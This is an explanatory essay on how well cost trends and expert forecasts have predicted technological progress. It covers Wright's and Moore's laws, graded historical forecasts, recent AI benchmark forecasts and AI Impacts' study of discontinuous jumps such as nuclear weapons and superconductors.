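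An experience curve gives the cost of a unit as aX^b, where X is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Each time X doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^b, called the learning rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at −0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23%.

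If Moore's law describes the cause of progress, a buyer who wants a cheaper technology can simply wait. If Wright's law describes it, somebody has to buy the expensive early units, and a government can speed up progress by subsidising them.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on yearly rather than cumulative production did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Each technology had only 10 to 39 years of data, so the formula's extra parameter mostly fitted noise. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between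 the remaining formulas.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate r and log cost changes at a rate μ, both laws hold at once, and

b = μ / r

Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, μ is −0.121 and r is 0.318, so the formula gives −0.38, the same as the direct estimate. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in cost per doubling was equivalent to an 11% fall per year.

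Market swings can make the two laws' predictions differ, but they affect cumulative production much less than yearly production, because a bad year slows the growth of the total without reducing it. For magnesium, the standard deviation of the annual growth rate was 0.63 for yearly production and 0.21 for cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws again on 51 technologies. Even when they gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. A forecaster who wants to know the cost in a given year might as well use Moore's law, since predicting production adds another source of error. That error can be large. For example, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's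 electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy.

Similar forecasts don't show why costs fall. Higher production could lower costs through experience, or lower costs could raise production by attracting buyers. Wars offer a partial test because governments increase production for reasons unrelated to price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, which found that stimulating demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies. The study also found that an exponential trend in time predicted costs about as well as Wright's law did.

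Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts once growth in production slows, as it eventually must. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at their current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if it follows Moore's law, but $12 to $15 if it follows Wright's law with plausible limits on growth. Forecasts for computing could diverge in the same way if chip sales stopped growing fast enough to pay for new factories.

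### Models against experts

Instead of extending a trend, organisations often ask experts what a technology will cost. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies. They collected experts' past forecasts, produced forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws using data up to the years when the experts made theirs, and compared both sets with costs in 2019.

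The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' past forecasts had been less accurate. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Vested interests can add to the problem. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

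Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies benefited from the same policies and share the same end date, so they don't provide six independent tests. The errors were also in the opposite direction from the slight bias that Farmer and Lafond found in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, so a forecaster can't reliably improve a trend forecast by always adjusting it up or always adjusting it down.

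Large computer models of the economy and the energy system had a similar problem. Climate scientists use these "integrated assessment models" to study ways of reducing emissions, and Baumgärtner and Farmer write that the models have substantially overestimated future renewable costs. In the latest large collection, with about 570 scenarios from 13 models, 85% of the scenarios still put the cost of building solar plants in 2040 above Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. Several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Much of the difference in cost came from outdated starting figures. After Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected these, most scenarios were close to their forecast.

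Extrapolation can only be compared with expert forecasts when there are past costs to extrapolate. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source for a new technology. In that case, it may help to ask them easier questions. In a 2024 method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then used the learning rates of existing technologies with similar characteristics. For solar modules, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the observed costs.

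This approach uses experts' knowledge of engineering without relying on their ability to guess prices. It also fits with Meng and colleagues' finding that the models' cost forecasts for 2030 were lower than the experts' for modular technologies, which are made of many standard units, and higher for less modular ones.

### Breaking costs into components

A total cost can depart from its trend even if each of its components stays on its own trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer studied the costs of solar and wind power in dozens of countries and separated the cost of the main equipment from the other costs of building a plant, such as installation and permits. Since 1990, both parts of solar's cost have fallen by about 12% a year. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of wind power have shown no long-run decline. A plausible reason is that much of the progress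 in turbines came from making them bigger, which also made them harder to install.

Suppose the turbine accounts for half the cost of a wind plant and its cost falls by 4% a year, while the other half stays constant. The total cost falls by 2% in the first year. After 25 years, the turbine costs about a third of what it did originally, and the total has fallen by about a third and is falling by only about 1% a year. Someone who fitted a single exponential to the early totals would conclude that the trend had broken, although neither component's trend had changed.

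Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast that in 2050 wind will cost $43 and solar $8. They tested their method by withholding the latest years of data and forecasting them. Their results are similar to those of simpler models for solar but materially different for wind. Human review can set a similar floor under the cost of decision support.

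Dividing a technology into components also requires assumptions. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that every manufacturer learns from all electrolysers built anywhere, or that some learning stays within one design or region. Reasonable choices between these assumptions produced materially different forecasts, even with identical learning rates. A forecast range based only on the noise in past costs omits this uncertainty.

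### Survivors, breaks and new inventions

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. Someone making a forecast early in those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. The results therefore show how well a forecaster can predict the costs of technologies that do improve, but not how likely a promising new technology is to improve.

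The original 66 were not a random sample either. Researchers had gathered whatever series they could find, and successful products are more likely to leave decades of published prices. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data, which excludes anything that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis with random halves of their technologies, but resampling can't correct a bias that affects the whole collection.

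The collection also isn't very varied. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, which Farmer and Lafond define to include metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the chemical industry's energy and raw material costs. Only four technologies are electronic hardware, and none is software. These gaps matter less for forecasts about technologies with their own long records, such as memory chips, but they matter a great deal when someone cites the study as evidence that the cost of AI decisions will keep falling at its recent rate.

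Trends also break. Moore lengthened his doubling time from one year to two, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves can describe the growth of chip performance too. Farmer and Lafond left several clear breaks in their data, so their error ranges allow for breaks of the size and frequency found in those 53 records, but not necessarily for larger or more frequent ones.

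However, their method adjusts slowly to a lasting change in the rate. If a forecaster averages the last 30 yearly changes, the estimated drift moves only a sixth of the way to its new value in the five years after the rate shifts. Averaging only the last five changes would remove the old rate completely by then, but the standard error of the drift would be almost two and a half times as large. Farmer and Lafond found that longer averages gave better forecasts, which suggests that noise was a bigger problem than changing rates in most of their records.

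Performance is harder to extrapolate than cost because its units are less stable. Farmer and Lafond studied only costs, partly because costs can be compared across technologies. Even a cost needs a fixed unit, though, and a modern transistor is very different from one made in 1970. No one has tested forecasts of performance measures such as METR's time horizon across dozens of technologies. The error formula could apply to the logarithm of a time horizon, but the 6,391 hindcasts don't show that it does.

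Forecasters also can't tell from a component's future cost what people will make with it. Someone who extrapolated transistor prices in 1970 could have predicted that computing would be very cheap by 1980, but could not have predicted spreadsheets from the trend. The trend could have helped them estimate when a small company would be able to afford a computer that ran one.

An invention that nobody has sold yet has no price trend to extrapolate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's law to estimate how the cost of fusion plants might fall. No commercial plant exists, so the cost of the first plant and the learning rate are both assumptions. The sixteenth plant would cost 66% as much as the first at a learning rate of 10%, and 41% as much at a rate of 20%. Wright's law doesn't predict when anyone will build the first plant.

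## The record of forecasts about when technologies would arrive

Well-informed people have often predicted when inventions would arrive, even when there was no price trend to extrapolate, and some of their predictions were decades too early or too late.

### Flight and atomic power

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints the remark without a source, but Wilbur recalled it himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. He added that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. He was telling a self-deprecating story seven years later, so he may have rounded the number.

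Wilbur was pessimistic because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced less lift than he had calculated. That winter they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, found errors in the figures they had relied on, and built a glider they could control in all three directions. Within about a year they had solved a problem that had looked like decades of work. People who knew less made even worse forecasts. On 9 October 1903, 69 days before the Wrights' first powered flight, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

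Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, records his warning to anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". His exact words are uncertain. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying that "we are not likely ever to be able" to achieve commercial atomic energy, while another account limits his claim to the means and knowledge of the time. The forecast in the biography was wrong, but the narrower claim was accurate because experimenters in 1933 were putting far more energy into their particle beams than they got out.

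Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. While crossing a street, he realised that an element whose nuclei released two neutrons for every one they absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though Szilard's recollection of the date was vaguer. He didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, which doesn't, and the patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on particles that nobody had found. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, and the first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

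### Fusion and the Fifth Generation

Fusion power has taken longer than predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no power plant runs on fusion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

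Some early dates for fusion depended on funding that the research never received. A 1976 plan by the US government's energy research agency gave several timetables, from a demonstration reactor around 1990 with the largest budget to no reactor at all with the smallest. Funding later fell below even the smallest budget. It would be unfair to count the 1990 date simply as a failed forecast, although the physics also turned out to be harder than the pioneers had expected.

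The engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project forecast their hardware fairly well but greatly overestimated what it would allow them to do. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. One target was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. By 1992 the ministry had spent roughly $400 million, most of what the project had asked for. The project's parallel computers reached the lower end of their speed target, more than 100 million logical inferences a second, but the applications fell far short. Good machine translation came more than twenty years later, from programs that learned from huge collections of text instead of applying logical rules.

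Stories like these can't show how accurate forecasters are, because nobody has counted the forecasts that came true. Someone who makes a thousand forecasts and gets 90% of them right has a hundred misses, as many as someone who makes a hundred and gets them all wrong. Collectors of failed forecasts also repeat quotations that nobody can trace. Thomas Watson of IBM is often said to have predicted a world market for five computers, but no record from the time supports the story.

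### Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000

A better method is to grade every forecast on a complete list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the five-point scale: 1 and 2 were for predictions that had come true, with 1 for remarkable ones and 2 for good ones, 3 was for "not yet", 4 for wrong and 5 for absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

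About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached 50% (Albright 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*).

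Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. This is slightly ambiguous, but Muehlhauser points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so Kahn and Wiener should have considered every innovation on the main list more likely than that.

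Suppose they had put 90% on every forecast. With 45% correct, their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. For computers and communication alone, with 80% correct, the score would be 0.17. Their confidence was reasonable in one field, and they extended it to all the others.

### Why computing did better

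Albright's explanation is that the capabilities of computers and communication equipment were already rising steadily in 1967, and their costs were falling. Forecasters had no comparable trend for hibernation. A forecast based on a steady trend can be right even if progress falls years behind. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 90,000 in 33 years. If progress had fallen ten years behind, the factor would still have been almost 3,000, and businesses would still have bought computers.

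The grading also favoured fast-moving fields. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, so one that arrived in 1975 counted as a success even if Kahn and Wiener had expected it in 1995. The economist John Kay reviewed the same forecasts and concluded that someone projecting the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than happened, and that electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little. This is consistent with Albright's 80%, because forecasts with a deadline come true when a field moves faster than expected, even though the forecaster misjudged the speed.

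Some of the successful forecasts were also easier to get right. "Multiple applications for lasers", one of the four best rated, could come true if only a few of the listed uses worked out, and lasers had existed since 1960. The forecast of hibernation for months could come true only if hibernation worked as described.

Even in computing, experts missed important developments. *Taking apart the roads ahead* recounts how Bill Gates had to rewrite his book *The Road Ahead* a year after it came out, because Microsoft had since reorganised its software business around the internet.

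### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts for around 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each forecast. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

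The average was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things.

| Category | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

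The three information categories together averaged 0.87, and the four physical ones averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 4% of the time. Their test treats the forecasts as independent, but many of them concern closely related systems.

The test was lenient. A technology counted as available if any country had a tested system, a company offered one for sale, or an army was using one experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored adoption, because armies often field new weapons only when a war requires them. A few of the forecasts may already have been true when they were made. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks had been firing laser-guided missiles through their guns since the 1980s.

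Some forecasts on the list also nearly contradict each other. One source predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted that an aircraft would carry one. At least one forecast in such a pair is almost certain to be right, however skilled the forecasters are. Kott and Perconti also made the test harsher by removing the original caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became an unconditional prediction. They graded the forecasts in 2018, two years before most of them were due.

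A more serious omission is that they didn't count technologies that arrived without appearing on the list, so a forecaster can score very well by naming only safe bets. They acknowledge the omission, and add that failing to predict an enemy's new weapon can do as much harm as predicting one that never comes.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38–39% of shorter-term ones. Most of the gap between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% could come from the grading rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded only if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, an arrival in 1995 would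 have counted as correct, but one in 2012 would not.

### Grading the futurists

Ray Kurzweil has probably had more of his forecasts graded than any other living futurist. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, was sceptical of self-assessment and recruited volunteers to grade 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. About 43% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", about the same share were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. The programmer Dan Luu, using a different selection of predictions and a much stricter standard, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

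Much of this range comes from how the graders read the predictions, since a friendly grader and a hostile one can honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *disappointment in the future* asked whether a Luddite movement that went from 5,000 members to 10,000 would count as the "growing" movement Kurzweil had predicted. Another prediction, about lighter and thinner computers, could refer to wearable devices or to small laptops.

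Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time, so the drop in accuracy from ten years ahead to twenty is more informative than either score alone. Accuracy would drop in this way if he was right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about its speed, because the gap between his dates and the real ones would widen with time.

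Science-fiction writers did about as well as Kahn and Wiener. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded more than 400 predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of those that were clearly right or wrong, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 35%.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 | Judges' average was "good" or better, by 2000 | about 45% |
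| Military sources | 20–29 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average grade) |
| Fye and colleagues' sample | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the period around the date | 14% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 10 | Volunteers' ratings of "true" or "weakly true" | about 43% |

The forecasts in the table differ in subject, difficulty and grading method, so readers can't use the last column to rank the forecasters.

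### Muehlhauser's doubts

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasts offer surprisingly little help in judging how far a charitable foundation can rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Many past forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise, but the records needed to check them no longer exist or contradict one another.

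Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. The physicist Enrico Fermi is a rare exception. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10 percent. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the later success of the chain reaction can't show that Fermi's number was wrong, although his forecast looks like a bad miss if only the phrase is remembered.

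Even when forecasts include probabilities, a grader needs something to compare the results with, because some questions are easy to get right. One small study that Kott and Perconti cite followed 18 forecasts about mental health care from 1981 to 2011, and 13 proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but an ordinary nurse in 1981 might have done as well as the experts. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same period or with a simple extrapolation. Almost no study of long-range forecasts includes either comparison.

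He also points out that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since few of them expected anyone to check their predictions. This probably matters most for popular books, where an exciting prediction sells better than an accurate one.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 forecasts to get better evidence, but was disappointed with it too. The study treated every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because the share had already passed 55% in 1985. Another forecast, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, was correct but had no date of arrival to grade.

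Hindsight can also bias grading, a problem Muehlhauser doesn't list. Graders know what happened, so they can easily read a vague sentence about portable computers as a description of the smartphone. They may also penalise a forecast for sounding dated when its substance is right. A study could reduce this bias by having people who don't know the outcome translate each forecast into a precise question before anyone grades it. This is nearly impossible for old forecasts, because everyone already knows roughly how technology developed in the twentieth century.

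The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts precise questions in advance and recording their probabilities. His questions were mostly about politics and economics, and few of the longest forecasts had come due by 2005, so his results don't show how well anyone can forecast a technology twenty years ahead. The measured decline in accuracy over longer periods was small, although people often cite his work as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. The typical gap between the experts' stated probabilities and what happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and 16 for forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead. The experts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell somewhat more.

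### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have also been wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. AlphaGo did so less than two years later.

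Since 2021, forecasters have answered precise questions about AI benchmarks and given probabilities, which removes two of Muehlhauser's objections. Most of their errors have been underestimates of progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%.

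The Forecasting Research Institute held a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and checked the forecasts for its shorter-term questions in 2025. The table gives the probabilities that AI experts and superforecasters had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
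|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. Still, both groups clearly expected slower AI progress. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The institute has since assembled a new panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

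The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Early in 2026 its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. For example, in the scenario, AI systems solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. The best published score at that time was about 75%.

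The scenario's first superhuman programmer appears in March 2027. If progress from the date of publication ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the programmer would appear around March 2028 instead. The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, already considered 2028 more likely than 2027 when the scenario came out. Kurzweil's 86% is a reason to treat self-grading with some suspicion, but these writers reported that they had been too optimistic. So far the scenario has overestimated the pace of progress, but its errors have been smaller than the superforecasters'. One year is a very short test, though, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions concern later years.

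Forecasters moved their dates for general AI later while benchmark scores were exceeding forecasts. At the end of 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was about 2031. By late July 2026, it was October 2032. The median for a weaker version was around 2026 for part of 2023, and by late July 2026 it was August 2028.

At least two things could explain this without any fault in the forecasts. Metaculus defines a general AI system partly by abilities that written benchmarks don't measure, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions, so language models could improve rapidly without bringing the date much closer. Forecasts like this also move as time passes. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, each year without it moves the median date one year later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The Metaculus median for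 general AI was about six years away at both dates, but the remaining time should have shrunk if forecasters had been surprised by progress relevant to the question. Nobody can grade these forecasts until the event happens or the dates pass.

### What separates early forecasts from late ones

A technology's field only partly indicates how well forecasts about it will do. Forecasts about information technology did better than others in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, but the Fifth Generation computing project came far too early, while the Wrights were working on aircraft. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are too optimistic, and gives wireless telephony and computers as exceptions.

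A forecast can be too early or too late depending on whether success requires many things to go right or only one of many attempts to work. Suppose a technology needs five separate parts, each with an 80% chance of being ready by a given date. If the parts are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and with ten parts it is 11%. Someone who considers only that each part is likely to be ready will predict the technology too early. Now suppose five teams independently try different approaches to a single problem, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so someone who judges each approach separately will predict success too late.

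Fusion power belongs mostly to the first type. A commercial plant has to confine the fuel, survive years of neutron damage, make some of its own fuel and sell electricity at a competitive price. Benchmark records belong to the second type, because many companies try many methods and the record depends only on the best result. A system that makes decisions in a hospital is more like a fusion plant, because its accuracy, its connection to patient records, the law and the staff all have to be ready at the same time. Forecasters could therefore both underestimate AI benchmark scores and overestimate the speed of automation.

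When attempts are quick and cheap, a problem that no one has been able to solve may be solved within a year or two. The Wrights could test a wing in minutes and build a new glider over a winter, so they had many chances to find their mistake. A large fusion experiment, by contrast, can take decades to plan and build.

This explanation fits the cases, but it was proposed after they happened, and a different one would probably fit them too. Chess and Go show how hard it is to apply in advance. Both have fixed rules, and many teams worked on each. Chess took much longer than Simon expected partly because the winning method needed enormous computing power. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Go came sooner than Coulom expected because researchers combined search with neural networks that learned which moves were promising. In 1957 a forecaster could have asked how much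 computing a chess champion would need and when it would be affordable, but in 2014 a forecaster could not have learned from any trend in the performance of existing Go programs that a better method was less than two years away.

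## How often progress jumps ahead of its trend

A forecaster who relies on trends needs to know how often progress jumps ahead of them, as it did with AlphaGo. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched the history of other technologies for sudden advances. AI Impacts, the group that ran it, studies the future of AI and last substantially changed the results in 2020.

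### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls an abrupt advance far above the extrapolated trend a discontinuity, and expresses its size in years. Suppose a measure stood at x0 when someone set the last record and had been rising by r a year. If a new advance takes it to x1 after t years, the size of the discontinuity is

D = (x1 − x0) / r − t

In AI Impacts' example, the record is 600 units and progress has been two units a year. Five years later, an invention reaches 800 units. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention is 95 years early.

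If the earlier growth was exponential with doubling time d, the formula becomes

D = d · log2(x1/x0) − t

Adding two units to 600 in a year is growth of 0.33%, which gives a doubling time of 208 years. At that rate, the same invention is only 81 years early.

AI Impacts counts any jump of at least ten years ahead of the trend and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers chose the shape and starting date of each trend by judgment and leaned towards exponential growth in unclear cases. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

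A jump's size in years depends heavily on how fast the technology was improving before. If it improves by 1% a year, an advance that makes it 2.7 times better equals a century of progress. If it doubles every two years, as chips did, a century of progress is a factor of about a million billion. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every 130 days, so a new model would have to multiply them by roughly 250 million to count as even a ten-year jump. A model that raised them tenfold overnight would upset most plans for automating decisions, but it would count as a jump of only 14 months. The definition therefore works for slow-moving technologies but misses jumps that would matter a great deal in computing.

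### Ten clear cases and one that failed

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, although its percentages are based on 38. Grace and her colleagues found ten events that each produced a large, robust discontinuity on at least one measure.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
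| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
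| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five were robust but amounted to less than a century of progress. The other 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or poorly recorded for the jumps to be clearly remarkable.

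Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as effective. Explosives had improved only about fourfold over the previous thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 times as effective as TNT would take about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years. Using more exact figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the trend still give more than 3,000.

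Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911 to 1986 the highest such temperature rose slowly to 35 kelvin (35 degrees above absolute zero), and most physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 K. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate at 0.41 K a year, so the 58 K rise in one year equalled 141 years of progress at that rate.

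AI Impacts examined penicillin's effect on syphilis in the United States and found no jump of even ten years' progress in cases or deaths. The sharpest fall in deaths, equal to five years of progress at the earlier rate, came around 1940, before the drug was available. Doctors already had a treatment based on arsenic and bismuth that cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished. Penicillin took about eight days, which was a huge improvement for patients, but arsenic drugs had been a huge improvement over mercury only three decades earlier. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, and penicillin may have produced a jump in the treatment of other infections.

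### Thresholds and new growth rates

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace argues that this is because the speed of an aircraft or missile counts only once it can cross the whole ocean. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were around four times as fast as the liners.

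Someone who tracked aeroplanes separately could have predicted this jump. The jump from missiles was predictable too. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. In both cases, steady progress on two separate trends produced a jump in the combined record.

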